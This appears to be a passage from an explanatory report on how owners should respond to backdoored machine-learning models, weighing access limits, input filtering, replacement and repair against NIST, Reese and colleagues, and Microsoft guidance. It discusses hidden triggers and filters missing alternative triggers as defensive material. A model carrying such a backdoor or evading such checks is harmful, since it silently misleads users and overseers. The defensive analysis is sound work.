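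Restricting access is the quickest option and leaves the model as accurate as before. The owner can stop returning scores, limit the number of queries, or accept inputs only from known users. None of these measures stops the original attacker if they are a known user. An owner who has already published the weights also can't recall every copy.

Filtering the inputs helps only if the filter recognises the trigger. Abad and colleagues argue that filters built around one pattern will miss alternative triggers by design, but they didn't test any filters. A safer precaution is to limit what a wrong answer can do, for example by having a person approve each payment the model recommends.

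Replacing the model is the better choice when a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone and a trustworthy replacement exists. Repair makes more sense when there is no such replacement, as long as the owner searches the repaired model for triggers again and doesn't use it for decisions that nobody checks.

### What do official and industry bodies advise?

In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, NIST says that pruning, retraining or fine-tuning can clean a model once a backdoor is detected. It warns that many defences assume a fixed trigger pattern, and calls protection against poisoned models in the supply chain a critical open problem. For generative AI, it suggests treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications to limit harm from attacker-controlled outputs. This is close to treating a backdoored model as compromised, but the advice also covers generative models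 with no known backdoor.

Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about repair. They call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Even so, one aim of the programme's second phase was to let organisations deploy altered models after removing the trigger. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations test models with a dedicated red team or certification body before critical use, check where data and models come from, filter inputs, monitor behaviour and invest in further research.

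Microsoft published its guidance in February 2026 with the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence that includes securing the development process, testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. It also advises organisations to fix problems quickly, but doesn't specify whether an owner should repair, replace or withdraw a flagged model.

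None of this advice requires owners to discard a backdoored model. Such a rule would be hard to apply while detectors still confuse natural shortcuts with planted backdoors, and expensive for anyone without a clean replacement. But the advice also gives no threshold for deciding when a repaired model is safe enough to use.
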